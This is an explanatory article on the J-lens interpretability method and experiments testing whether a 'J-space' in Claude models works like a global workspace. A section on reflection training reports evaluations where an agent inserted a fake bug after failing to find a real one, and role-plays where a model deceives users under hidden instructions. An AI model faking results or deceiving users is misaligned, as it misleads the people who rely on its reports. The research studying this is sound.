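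According to Nanda, the tuned lens fails because it learns which final predictions tend to follow from an activation, including conclusions the model has not yet computed. If activations representing Mars usually lead to "red", the tuned lens can output "red" before the model has made that association. The Jacobian measures the effect of a very small change, which Nanda says is too small to set off the further processing that would produce those associations.

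Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew the hidden intermediate result. The J-lens ranked that result higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for chains of facts and large for rhymes, spelling mistakes, arithmetic and questions in other languages. On chains of facts, removing the J-lens directions also disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions, which suggests that the J-lens directions are closer to the ones the model uses.

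However, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. This matters less because the lens is meant for reading the activation as it is rather than predicting what will follow from it. Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to its use of later positions. That advantage was only slight when Gurnee and colleagues restricted the calculation to the current position, although they still found the J-lens's readings more useful in the earlier layers.

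Nanda's group repeated the tests on Qwen with new prompts. The lens worked for spelling mistakes and other languages, but the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks the failures could be due to experimental error or to Qwen being a weaker model.

### What the J-space is

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its residual stream, and the J-lens vectors together typically span the whole stream. Any activation is then some combination of these vectors, so this property does not distinguish one activation from another. The J-space is therefore not a small region of the stream set aside for reportable contents.

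Gurnee and colleagues therefore add two restrictions. A point belongs to the J-space only if it is a combination of at most *k* J-lens vectors with no negative coefficients. They usually set *k* to 25 or less because about 25 vectors were active at a time in their measurements, but they call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

Three evenly spaced arrows drawn from the centre of a flat surface show what the restrictions do. Adding positive multiples of two neighbouring arrows can reach any point between them, so with *k* = 2 the arrows cover the whole surface. With *k* = 1 they cover only the three lines along the arrows, although those lines still spread out across the whole surface. Similarly, the J-space consists of a great many thin wedges that extend through the residual stream in all directions.

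Most activations lie outside these wedges. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point that can be built from *k* vectors, and the remainder is the difference between the activation and that point. An algorithm finds the component approximately by choosing the vectors one at a time. A larger *k* moves part of the remainder into the J-space component, so how small the J-space is depends partly on the *k* used to define it.

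Dehaene and Naccache point out that the J-space has no units of its own, whereas the workspace in their theory has its own neurons. The same numbers in the residual stream carry both reportable contents and everything else.

### Swapping and removing a concept

Researchers can also use the lens to change an activation. The simplest change is steering, which adds a multiple of a J-lens vector to the activation. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the vector. A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts in the activation and leaves the rest unchanged.

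In an example stream with only three numbers, the vector for the source concept, "soccer", is *v*ₛ = (1, 0, 0), the vector for the target, "rugby", is *v*ₜ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is *h* = (3, 0.8, 5).

1. Find the amounts of the two vectors that reproduce the part of *h* they can account for. Only *v*ₜ contributes to the second number, so 0.8 = 0.8 × *c*ₜ and *c*ₜ = 1. The first number then gives 3 = *c*ₛ + 0.6, so *c*ₛ = 2.4.
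2. Exchange the amounts, so that (2.4, 1) becomes (1, 2.4).
3. Rebuild the activation. The first number becomes 1 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.44 and the second becomes 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92. Neither vector touches the third number, so the result is (2.44, 1.92, 5).

The first step is necessary because the two vectors overlap. The inner product of *h* with *v*ₛ is 3, which is more than 2.4 because it also includes some of the "rugby" in the activation. In general, if *V* is the matrix whose columns are the two vectors, multiplying *h* by the pseudoinverse of *V* gives the amounts *c*. The new activation is *h* + *V*(*c*′ − *c*), where *c*′ is *c* with its two entries swapped.

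Ablation is less precise when vectors overlap. Removing "soccer" from the same activation gives (0, 0.8, 5), which also reduces the inner product for "rugby" from 2.44 to 0.64. A swap can add only as much of the target as there was of the source, so it does little if the model was hardly using the source's J-lens vector.

Nanda expects errors in the lens to matter more for these interventions than for reading. If a J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses, ablation leaves part of the concept behind, and steering adds the error along with the concept.

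### Naming a chosen item

Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as sports, and then name it in one word. They applied the lens just before the model answered. When "Soccer" was high on the lens's list, the model answered "Soccer". Across the categories, the lens usually ranked the candidate answers in the same order as the model's predictions.

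Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, considers the possibility that the J-space only reflects a choice the model makes elsewhere, as a scoreboard follows a game without affecting it. To test this, the researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every position, and the model answered "Rugby". They repeated the test with other items, always choosing a target outside the model's ten most likely answers. The swap brought the target into the top five in 88% of trials.

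This rules out the scoreboard explanation, but some success was expected because the lens selects directions for their effect on output. Reaching the top five is also an easier standard than being the model's actual answer. In Nanda's replication on Qwen, the swaps had a weak but positive effect.

### Reporting an injected word

A second experiment distinguishes being ready to say a word from being about to say it. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any it detected. They had injected nothing, but when they started its answer with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had already listed "elephant" while the model was reading the question, which suggested that the model was filling in its report from the J-space contents at those earlier positions.

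They then added the J-lens vector for a single word, such as "lightning", while the model was reading the question. In most trials the model named the injected word at the point in the answer where the report belonged. The word did not appear earlier in the answer, though it might have if the injection had simply made it more likely everywhere. Later positions could evidently retrieve the injected content when the task required it.

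The results show that the model's report draws on the J-space. They are weaker evidence of introspection, in the sense of noticing that a thought came from outside. The model had an answer ready even without an injection, so it could name the right word without distinguishing a planted thought from one of its own.

### The J-space part of a concept and the rest

Other directions that represent the same concept might support report just as well as the J-space does, and neither experiment rules this out. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about a concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, made of at most 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for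 only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance, measured by squared length.

They repeated the item-naming swaps with each part, after scaling all the changes to the same size.

| What the researchers swapped | Target reached the top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

Injection gave a similar pattern. The model reported the J-space component nearly as often as a pure J-lens vector, but rarely reported the remainder, even when the remainder was several times stronger.

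The remainder's small effect could still have passed through the J-space, because later layers might have used the remainder to work out the concept again and written it into the J-space, where the model could report it. The researchers blocked this route by holding the amounts of the relevant J-lens vectors at their original values at every position and layer. The remainder's effect then fell to zero in the swap experiment and nearly to zero in the injection experiment.

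The 59% and the 5% compare the two parts at equal strength rather than at their normal strengths. A component with 6% or 7% of the variance has about a quarter of the full vector's length, so the researchers had to enlarge it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. We also don't know how much of the remainder identifies the concept, since it includes anything else that made one request different from the others. The blocking test is better evidence, because it traces even the remainder's small effect to the J-space.

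### What the lens misses

The lens has a vector for each token, but many concepts have no token of their own. It shows "prompt injection" as two words, and "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". Nanda doubts that concepts and tokens ever match one to one. Many models split numbers into individual digits, for example, but a model that has computed "twenty-two" probably has a single direction for it.

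Conversely, several tokens can stand for the same concept. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues note that a vocabulary may have separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", along with punctuation that has no meaning of its own. They call the model's actual workspace, if it has one, the "W-space", and expect the J-space to match only part of it. An experiment on the whole J-space could then miss some of the workspace's contents and include things outside it.

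The J-lens's output depends heavily on the model's vocabulary, as an example from Nanda's group shows. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". The lens listed these tokens when Qwen read puns, crossword clues and lines that might be poetry. When the researchers steered against them, Qwen was less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The finding is preliminary. If an English-language model has a similar representation but no single token for it, the J-lens could not name it.

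Gurnee and colleagues tried two ways around the problem. For their "template lens", they had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words, and derived a direction for each word from the model's average activation at the end of its passages. This method worked about as well for long words as for short ones. In a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", while swapping only the first fragments of the two names did not. But the template lens sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, like the tuned lens. Their "oracle lens" trains further models to describe an activation in short phrases. It produced "personal leverage over him" on a text about blackmail, but it takes far more resources to build.

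Longer names would still not show how concepts are related. We can't tell from a list with "dog", "cat" and "chase" which animal is chasing the other. Gurnee and colleagues think that the model may bind its concepts together in ways the lens cannot show.

Some lists also make no sense to a human reader. This is normal in roughly the first third of the network and also happens at some positions in the middle layers. The averaging may introduce noise, the concept may have no single-token name, or the researchers may fail to recognise what the words have in common. In the early layers, the averaged matrix may also be inaccurate because the final layer is so far away. An unreadable list therefore does not show that the model has no reportable content there.

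## Which tasks depend on these representations

Workspace theory makes predictions about how a system performs tasks, as well as what it can report. If the J-space is a workspace, a model should be able to load contents into it on request and reason with them silently, and its routine processing should continue when experimenters alter those contents. Gurnee and colleagues tested these predictions, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

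### Holding a thought while copying a sentence

In one test, the model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. When the researchers applied the lens partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" ranked first over a range of layers, and "lemon" was sometimes close behind. At some layers, the list included words for the mental task itself, such as "thinking", "imagine" and "focused". In the last few layers, the list switched to "edly", the next piece of the word.

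The model could also calculate while it copied. When it was told to work out 3² − 2, the lens listed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", and in later layers "seven". None of these words appeared in the copied text.

Over many such trials, the concept almost never appeared in the J-space when the prompt gave no instruction about it. It appeared often when the model was told to think about it, and less often when the model was told it was irrelevant. However, much of this effect is priming rather than control. For concepts and sums, just mentioning the target put it in the J-space on most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it added only a little. In every model tested, calling the target irrelevant kept it well below the level that a bare mention produced, which is better evidence for control.

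After instructions such as "whatever you do, do not think about X", the target appeared about as often as when it was only mentioned. Similarly, people told not to think of a white bear think of one more often than people given no instruction.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked at what else was in the J-space when suppression failed. They told the model not to think about each of 40 concepts, and the forbidden concept reached the lens's top five in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. In the base model, before its training as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. None of these words appeared in either model when the instruction was to think about the concept. Dehaene and Naccache, who had suggested looking for signs of error detection, regard the words as something similar. But the experiment doesn't establish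 that the failure produced them, because suppression succeeded too rarely to provide much of a comparison. The words may be a response to the prohibition itself.

A task that requires the model to report a concept can also bring that concept into the J-space without naming it. In another test, the model read one of two questions and then a passage. When the question was which word came next, the model used grammatical information to supply an adjective correctly, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens's list. When the question was what part of speech came next, the model also used this information, and the lens listed "adjective" at three positions in the same passage.

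Instructions seem to change the J-space much more than they change the rest of the model's representation of a text. In one experiment, the model read JavaScript code and was told to imagine that the code was in Python. A probe measured the rest of the representation. The probe was a direction that distinguishes real Python from other code, with its J-space component removed. The instruction raised "python" in the J-space by several standard deviations but hardly changed the probe's reading, although real Python code did change it. The pattern was similar for tense, part of speech and capital letters, with real examples changing the probes' readings by three to six standard deviations. A real past-tense sentence changed the tense probe's reading by six, yet "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

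### Hidden steps in reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider and then recall how many legs it has. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the lens listed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

They used the same method on a rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model had "fight" in its J-space before it began the second line, which it ended with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" in the J-space changed the ending to "the morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" is more informative than the change in the rhyme itself, because it shows that the model was using the planned rhyme to choose the words before it.

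They then tested 50 factual questions with a known hidden step, replacing the concept in that step with a random one from the same category. The answer implied by the new concept became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Requiring the top choice is stricter than the top-five standard used in the item-naming test.

A swap could also succeed if the vector for "ant" happened to contain some of the direction for "6", because the swap would then insert the answer along with the animal. To check this, the researchers compared swapping the hidden concept with swapping the answer directly, at different depths. Swapping the hidden concept had its effect about 17% earlier in the network, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

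Arithmetic gives a clearer test, because the same number can play different roles in a calculation. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 rising to the top in that order in Opus 4.5. The researchers confirmed the order without the lens, by using average activations from other sums to replace each result with another value. Each replacement changed the answer at about the depth where the lens had shown the original result. They then made swaps in Sonnet 4.5.

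| Swap | Calculation this implies | Model's top answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 49 |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |
| 4 or 17 for another number | A different first sum | 49 |

Inserting 63 in one place led to 133 and in the other led to 70, so the model was applying the remaining steps to 63, not simply reading an answer from its vector. But changing 4 or 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the model did the first addition outside the J-space and placed only the result there.

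Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with the rest of each concept's representation, as they had in their tests of report. For each hidden concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it through different clues, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the result into a J-space component, made of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component held only about 10% to 15% of the variance.

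| Swapped in 90 questions | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space contents held fixed | 6% |

The remainder's 28% is not negligible, but most of that effect apparently passed through the J-space, as did its smaller effect on report. In the last row, holding the J-space contents fixed blocks the new concept but also keeps the original one in place, so "China" in the remainder may be competing with "France" in the J-space. The 6% shows that the J-space content nearly always prevailed in such a conflict, but we can't infer from it what the remainder could do if the J-space contained neither country.

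### One fact in routine and flexible work

A model must identify the language of a Spanish passage both to continue the passage and to answer questions about it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model both kinds of task and swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
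| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway through (it does) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first four kinds of question on essentially every trial but left the other two tasks largely unaffected. Yet "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all six tasks. A word on the lens's list may therefore play no role in the model's current task, and only an intervention can show whether it does.

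The comparison is not perfectly even, because a model continuing a passage gets more evidence of the language from each Spanish word it writes, while answers to the other questions are only a word or two long. But the model also had the passage when it was asked to name the language, and it still answered incorrectly. The simplest explanation is that continuing a text uses a more direct route from the words to the output that does not depend on the language's name.

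In a second experiment, information about line length appeared in the J-space only when the model needed it to answer a question. To predict line breaks in text with lines of roughly equal length, a model has to track how many characters a line contains. The researchers used eleven such passages. When the model continued one of them, it broke the line in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-space. When they asked how long the line was, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions in the prompt. When they asked for the first letter of the line's length, numbers appeared at even more positions, though the model wrote only "F".

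They then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. The stated length became 65, and the first letter became "S", as in "sixty". The line break stayed where it was, but this adds little evidence by itself, because the J-space held no numbers to swap during that task. The main finding is that the numbers were absent when the model broke the line correctly and appeared when it had to report the length or work with it.

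Gurnee and colleagues compare this with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can guess an object's location better than chance while reporting that they see nothing. Unlike these people, the model could report the length as soon as someone asked. Dehaene and Naccache consider this shift from routine to accessible information one of the closest parallels with human conscious access.

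### Removing the whole J-space

These experiments each changed one concept that the researchers had chosen in advance. To see which abilities depend on the J-space more generally, Gurnee and colleagues removed its strongest contents during whole tasks:

1. At each token position and layer, they found the ten J-lens vectors most active in the residual stream.
2. They spared any vector whose token was among the model's ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, so as not to delete the word it was about to write.
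3. They removed the part of the activation along each of the other vectors and let the run continue.

They did this at light, medium and heavy strengths, which differed in how many layers the ablation covered. As a control, they removed random directions over the medium range of layers. Heavy ablation reduced the model's score on questions with a hidden step from close to 100% to almost zero. Its predictions of ordinary text changed much less at most positions. Where they did change, the original prediction had usually depended on something the model inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. After the ablation, the model gave a fluent but generic continuation.

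The researchers then ran fourteen tasks and compared the results with those of the unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

| Effect of ablation on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even at heavy strength | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD), judging sentiment, judging grammatical acceptability (CoLA) |
| Fell well below the unaltered Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia questions (TriviaQA), questions with a hidden step, translating, writing sonnets |
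| Depended on whether the model wrote out its working | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), with written steps and without |

Performance on the mathematics problems was much more robust when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held intermediate results that would otherwise have been in the J-space.

The five unaffected tasks show that the ablation didn't simply break the model. But in all five, the answer is a label, one of a few options or a phrase already in the text, while the seven tasks that suffered most require the model to produce its own wording. J-lens vectors promote particular words, so removing them may impair word-finding as well as reasoning. The ablation spares the ten most likely next tokens, which protects the next word but not one that the model will need a sentence later.

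Two pairs of tasks are good evidence for this explanation. Exam questions and trivia questions both draw on stored facts, but only the exam questions come with possible answers, and only the trivia scores collapsed. Finding the odd one out and completing an analogy both require working out how words are related, but only the odd-one-out task includes the answer among its options, and performance held up on that task but not on analogies.

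However, when the researchers ablated the J-space only in the first third of the workspace layers, the model still wrote coherent stories, which an AI grader rated only slightly lower in quality. The stories contained less language about what characters felt, and the model's descriptions of its own or another person's experience became detached and mechanical. So writing freely does not always require the J-space contents in those layers. The sonnets may have suffered more because rhyming requires planning ahead, or because the main ablation covered other layers.

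Dehaene and Naccache suggested a test that keeps the form of the answer constant. In trace conditioning, an animal learns to link two events separated by a gap, such as a sound and a puff of air a second or two after it ends. People must be aware of the link to learn it, unless the two events overlap. Jack Lindsey of the Anthropic team proposed testing Claude on word sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words between them. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired the model's predictions over longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. The model has to produce the same kind of word in both cases, so difficulty in finding words is a less likely explanation, though a longer gap may make the task harder in other ways.

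### Naming a concept and avoiding it

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test from research on unconscious perception. Someone who has barely glimpsed a word may be more likely to say it when asked for the first word that comes to mind. Avoiding the word on purpose is harder, and researchers treat success in avoiding it as a sign that the person was conscious of the word.

Gurnee and colleagues adapted this for Sonnet 4.5 with sentences that imply something without naming it. One sentence mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. The researchers kept 63 items on which the implied answer got at least 85% probability when the model was supposed to name it and at most 15% when it was supposed to avoid it. They then ablated the J-lens vector for the implied answer, such as "France", at one of two depths.

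In the late workspace layers, the ablation made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction, as we would expect if those layers already hold the word the model is preparing to say. In the early workspace layers, the same ablation hardly affected naming, but the model failed to avoid the country about five times as often. Disturbing the model equally with another concept of the same kind increased these failures much less.

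Removing the vector increases failures, so the model seems to need an early representation of France to rule it out. If the vector only made the model more likely to say its word, removing it should reduce mentions of France. Dehaene and Naccache compare ruling out France to the prefrontal cortex's role in suppressing a strong response.

The naming result is harder to reconcile with a simple division between flexible and routine work. Inferring France from croissants and a tower requires a step that isn't in the text, much like inferring a spider from its web, yet the model did it without the early J-space content. It may have used another route. When a model has two routes, removing one can make that route look unnecessary, as He and Wu found in their purpose-built models. A swap is more disruptive because it inserts a rival concept as well as removing the original. Ablating a concept and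 swapping it may therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the same task needs the J-space.

### Changing silent reasoning by training reports

If a model reasons with the same representations it uses for report, changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts in that situation, even if nobody asks it to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

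The researchers first collected unfinished transcripts of the model working on tasks. They added a question to the end of each, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote an answer using principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to produce the answer from the transcript and question alone. They trained it only on these answers, not on how to continue the tasks.

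One evaluation used 27 transcripts in which an agent had looked for a software bug, failed to find one and inserted a fake one. The model had to summarise the agent's progress without being prompted to reflect. The other evaluation used 100 role-play scenarios in which the model had hidden instructions to deceive a user. An AI grader scored the responses from 0 for full honesty to 1 for full deception. The researchers also repeated the tests after ablating J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "transparent", that had become more active during training.

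| Model | Fake bugs | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, with ablation | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, with ablation | 0.22 | 0.23 |

In the fake-bug test, the ablation removed nearly all of the improvement but did not change the original model's score, so training evidently changed the model's behaviour through the J-space contents it added. The role-play result is weaker evidence because the ablation also made the original model more deceptive, by 0.10 compared with 0.18 in the trained model. The remaining improvement must depend on other words or on changes that the lens does not capture.

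The improvement alone would not be strong evidence for a workspace. A model trained on thousands of passages about honesty might become more honest for many reasons, and other theories would also predict some transfer from saying to doing. The ablation ties the result more closely to the J-space, although removing a similar number of unrelated word directions would be a useful comparison. The ablation shows that these concepts affect behaviour, but not how many reasoning steps lead from "honestly" to an admission that the bug is fake.

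### Predicting which tasks need the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that a model can still do without the J-space "automatic", and suggest that the word could be defined this way for language models. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, whatever the experiments found. To use the claim as evidence for a workspace, researchers would need another way to tell which tasks are automatic. In people, psychologists check, for example, whether practice has made a task fast and whether a second task disrupts it.

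The language and line-length experiments largely avoid the problem, because the researchers chose tasks for which the distinction seemed clear and the theory predicted which answers would change. Their other results fit the distinction less well. They list one-step recall of facts among the automatic tasks, but performance on trivia questions collapsed under ablation. Finding the odd one out seems to require a fresh comparison each time, yet performance on that task held up. In the arithmetic problem, the model did its first addition outside the J-space and the later steps at least partly through it.

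Gurnee and colleagues propose the more precise rule that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to an operation that only the context specifies. Predicting a line break always uses the line's character count in the same way, but answering a question can require the count itself, its first letter or anything else about it. The rule therefore explains why the model uses the J-space to answer questions about the count but not to predict line breaks. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space.

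How often a task appears in training could serve as an independent measure. If training builds dedicated links for common pairings and relies on a shared format for rare ones, the model should depend less on the J-space for chains of facts that its training text often connects directly. Researchers could take a model whose training text is public and rank chains by how often the text connects them, before measuring the effect of swaps. They could also train a model repeatedly on one new combination of operations and check whether swaps gradually stop changing its answers. If the repeated training made no difference, the form of the answer would become a more likely explanation for the pattern in the fourteen tasks.

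## How contents enter and how many fit at once

Workspace theory also predicts that contents enter the workspace abruptly and that only a few fit at once. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues first had to find where in the network the J-space behaves like a workspace.

### Finding the workspace layers

The researchers measured 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbered them by percentage of depth. At each layer, they measured how similar the J-lens vectors for different tokens are to one another, then compared these patterns between layers. Two layers match well if, for example, "cat" lies near "dog" and far from "tax" in both, even if the vectors point in different directions in each layer. The layers formed three blocks, covering roughly the first third of the network, a long middle stretch and a short final one. Measuring only some of the layers makes the edges between blocks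 look sharper than they are, and in some models the change is more gradual.

Several other properties of the lens change at about the same depths.

| Property | First third | Middle | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lens's top words include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly more often | Jumps steeply |
| A few words score far above the rest | Hardly at all | Strongly | Less strongly |
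| The same word stays on top from one position to the next | About as often as chance | Much more often than chance | Falls back towards chance |
| Share of the residual stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors spread over | Small | Large | Larger still |

The third property helps separate themes from individual words. A paragraph's subject should stay near the top of the list over many positions, while a readout that follows the text token by token changes constantly.

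From these measurements, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that the workspace layers run from about 38% to about 92% of the model's depth. After that point, the lens mainly shows the token the model is about to output. The upper boundary is less certain than the lower one because next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle layers too. The researchers have no principled way to tell a workspace representation from one that prepares the output.

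The lower boundary may reflect the lens's inaccuracy in the early layers rather than the model itself. A method that doesn't use the lens provides some support for a special middle region. According to Huang and Wang, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) measured information that attention heads carry only in combination. They found a core of such heads in the middle layers of trained models but not in untrained ones, and removing these heads disproportionately damaged mathematical reasoning.

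Huang and Wang also repeated the layer measurements on nine open vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the vectors spread out at the start of the estimated workspace, much as they did in Claude. The three Gemma models had no such clear division. Their vectors kept a similar arrangement through most layers, and in one model they never spread out much. In all nine models, the final answer became readable mainly within the estimated workspace. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Huang and Wang had used the lens's readouts, along with the geometry, to estimate where the workspace was.

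### Blending two countries

To find out how contents enter, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a word that was partly one country and partly another. A transformer starts by converting each token into a vector, called its embedding. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two:

(1 − *α*)*e*_B + *α* *e*_A

At *α* = 0 the model receives country B, at *α* = 1 it receives country A, and at *α* = 0.5 it receives an equal blend. The experiment used 16 pairs of countries and placed each blend in 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". For each pair and sentence, the experiment varied *α* from 0 to 1 and recorded the activation at the position of the blend in every layer.

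Their main measurement does not use the lens. At each layer, they drew a line from the activation for pure B to the activation for pure A, and measured how far along it the blended activation lay. If *h* is the blended activation, this share is

*s* = (*h* − *h*_B) · (*h*_A − *h*_B) / |*h*_A − *h*_B|²

which equals 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. If a layer merely passed on the mixture, a blend with 30% of country A would give a share of about 0.3. The early layers behaved roughly like this. From about 38% of the depth, the share stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched between them at a threshold value of *α*.

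The switch happens over several layers. The researchers measured how much *α* had to change for the share to go from 10% to 90%. In a layer that follows the mixture exactly, this takes a change of 0.8. The required change fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of the depth, so most of the sharpening happens before or around the start of the workspace layers. The part of the activation along the two countries' J-lens vectors had a somewhat sharper transition than the part outside the J-space and reached its sharpest point earlier.

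An unblended country began to appear on the lens's list after only a few layers, well before the 38% mark, while an evenly blended one did not appear until about that depth. So the early J-space is not always empty, although these early readings may reflect little more than the word at that position.

Gurnee and colleagues then examined individual sentences at the most ambiguous blend for each pair, the value of *α* at which the two countries were balanced on average. In the early layers, most shares were near 0.5. About halfway through the network, the J-space shares had split into two clusters near 0 and 1, while many of the shares for the rest of the activation were still in between. Deeper in the network, both sets of shares formed two clusters.

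Experimenters also find two clusters of responses at the threshold in brains, but there the same stimulus produces a strong response on one trial and a weak one on another. A language model given the same input computes the same activations each time, apart from rounding. The two clusters in Claude come from differences between sentences, which may each have a slightly different threshold. If the transition is steep for every sentence, small differences in threshold are enough to produce two clusters. The clusters therefore confirm that the transition is steep, but they are not separate evidence of ignition.

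### Plateaus and jumps in other models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used a similar method in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* and found that transformers switch abruptly between many kinds of input. They took the activations from two prompts after the first layer, blended them in 50 steps, and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The last-layer activation hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. They call the flat stretches stable regions.

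They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from books, on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. The jumps were sharper later in training and in larger models. A blend usually crossed only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates changed sign, so the jump was not a single neuron switching on. Two prompts with almost the same meaning, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave a nearly straight line in the smallest Qwen2 model, as if both lay in one region.

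These results suggest a more ordinary explanation for the blended countries. A model predicts text better if it treats a slightly distorted "France" as France, and training would produce sharp boundaries between words for that reason alone. Janiak and colleagues measured only the final output, so their experiment doesn't show at what depth the model settles on one input. In the Claude experiment, the switch is complete at about the depth where the lens becomes readable, and the J-space part sharpens first. The rest of the activation follows, but the order alone doesn't establish that the J-space causes this. Researchers could test it by holding the two countries' J-lens amounts at their blended values and checking whether the rest of the activation still settles on one country.

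Janiak and colleagues saw similar plateaus in several other model families but not in Gemma, the family where Huang and Wang found the least distinct layers. This may be a coincidence, since the two groups tested different generations of Gemma.

### What all-or-none entry would require

In the first draft of their commentary, written before the blending experiment, Dehaene and Naccache objected that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". On their account, entry into the workspace should be all-or-none, although a content can be more or less intense once inside. Entry should also be competitive, depending on whether other contents already occupy the limited space.

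They proposed three tests. The first was to show a picture at increasing contrast to a model that accepts images. J-space activity should switch on at a threshold, while activity in earlier layers outside the J-space should rise steadily. The second was to show pictures exactly at the threshold and look for two clusters of responses. The third was to ask the model to hold two concepts in mind at once and see whether one interferes with the other.

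The blending experiment is related to the first two tests, but it tests how the model chooses between two interpretations rather than whether a weak content gets in. A blend always contains a full word's worth of evidence, divided between two countries, and one of them always wins. A faint picture, by contrast, may fail to register at all, and the theory is largely about such failures, as when someone doesn't notice the gorilla. A closer test would gradually fade a country's embedding into a neutral one, with and without other contents competing for the J-space.

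In a later note, Dehaene and Naccache accept that the J-space moves quickly to an all-or-none representation of one possibility. They still consider it unclear whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace.

### Four measures of capacity

Estimates of how much the J-space holds range from one or two contents to about 25, because they count different things.

| What Gurnee and colleagues measured in Sonnet 4.5 | Result |
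|---|---|
| J-lens vectors active at one position and layer | About 25 |
| Share of the activation's variance that these vectors explain | Less than 10% |
| Unrelated words from a list that are readable in at least one workspace layer | About 6 |
| Unrelated words from a list that are readable in a single layer | 1 or 2 |

To count the active vectors, the researchers rebuilt each activation from J-lens vectors and measured how much each extra vector improved the match. Any extra direction improves it a little, so they repeated the process with random directions and stopped counting when a J-lens vector helped less than a random one. The count was near zero in the first third of the network and levelled off at a median of about 25 in the workspace layers, though it varied considerably between contexts. The J-lens vectors' share of the variance, less than 10%, also excludes what random directions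 would explain.

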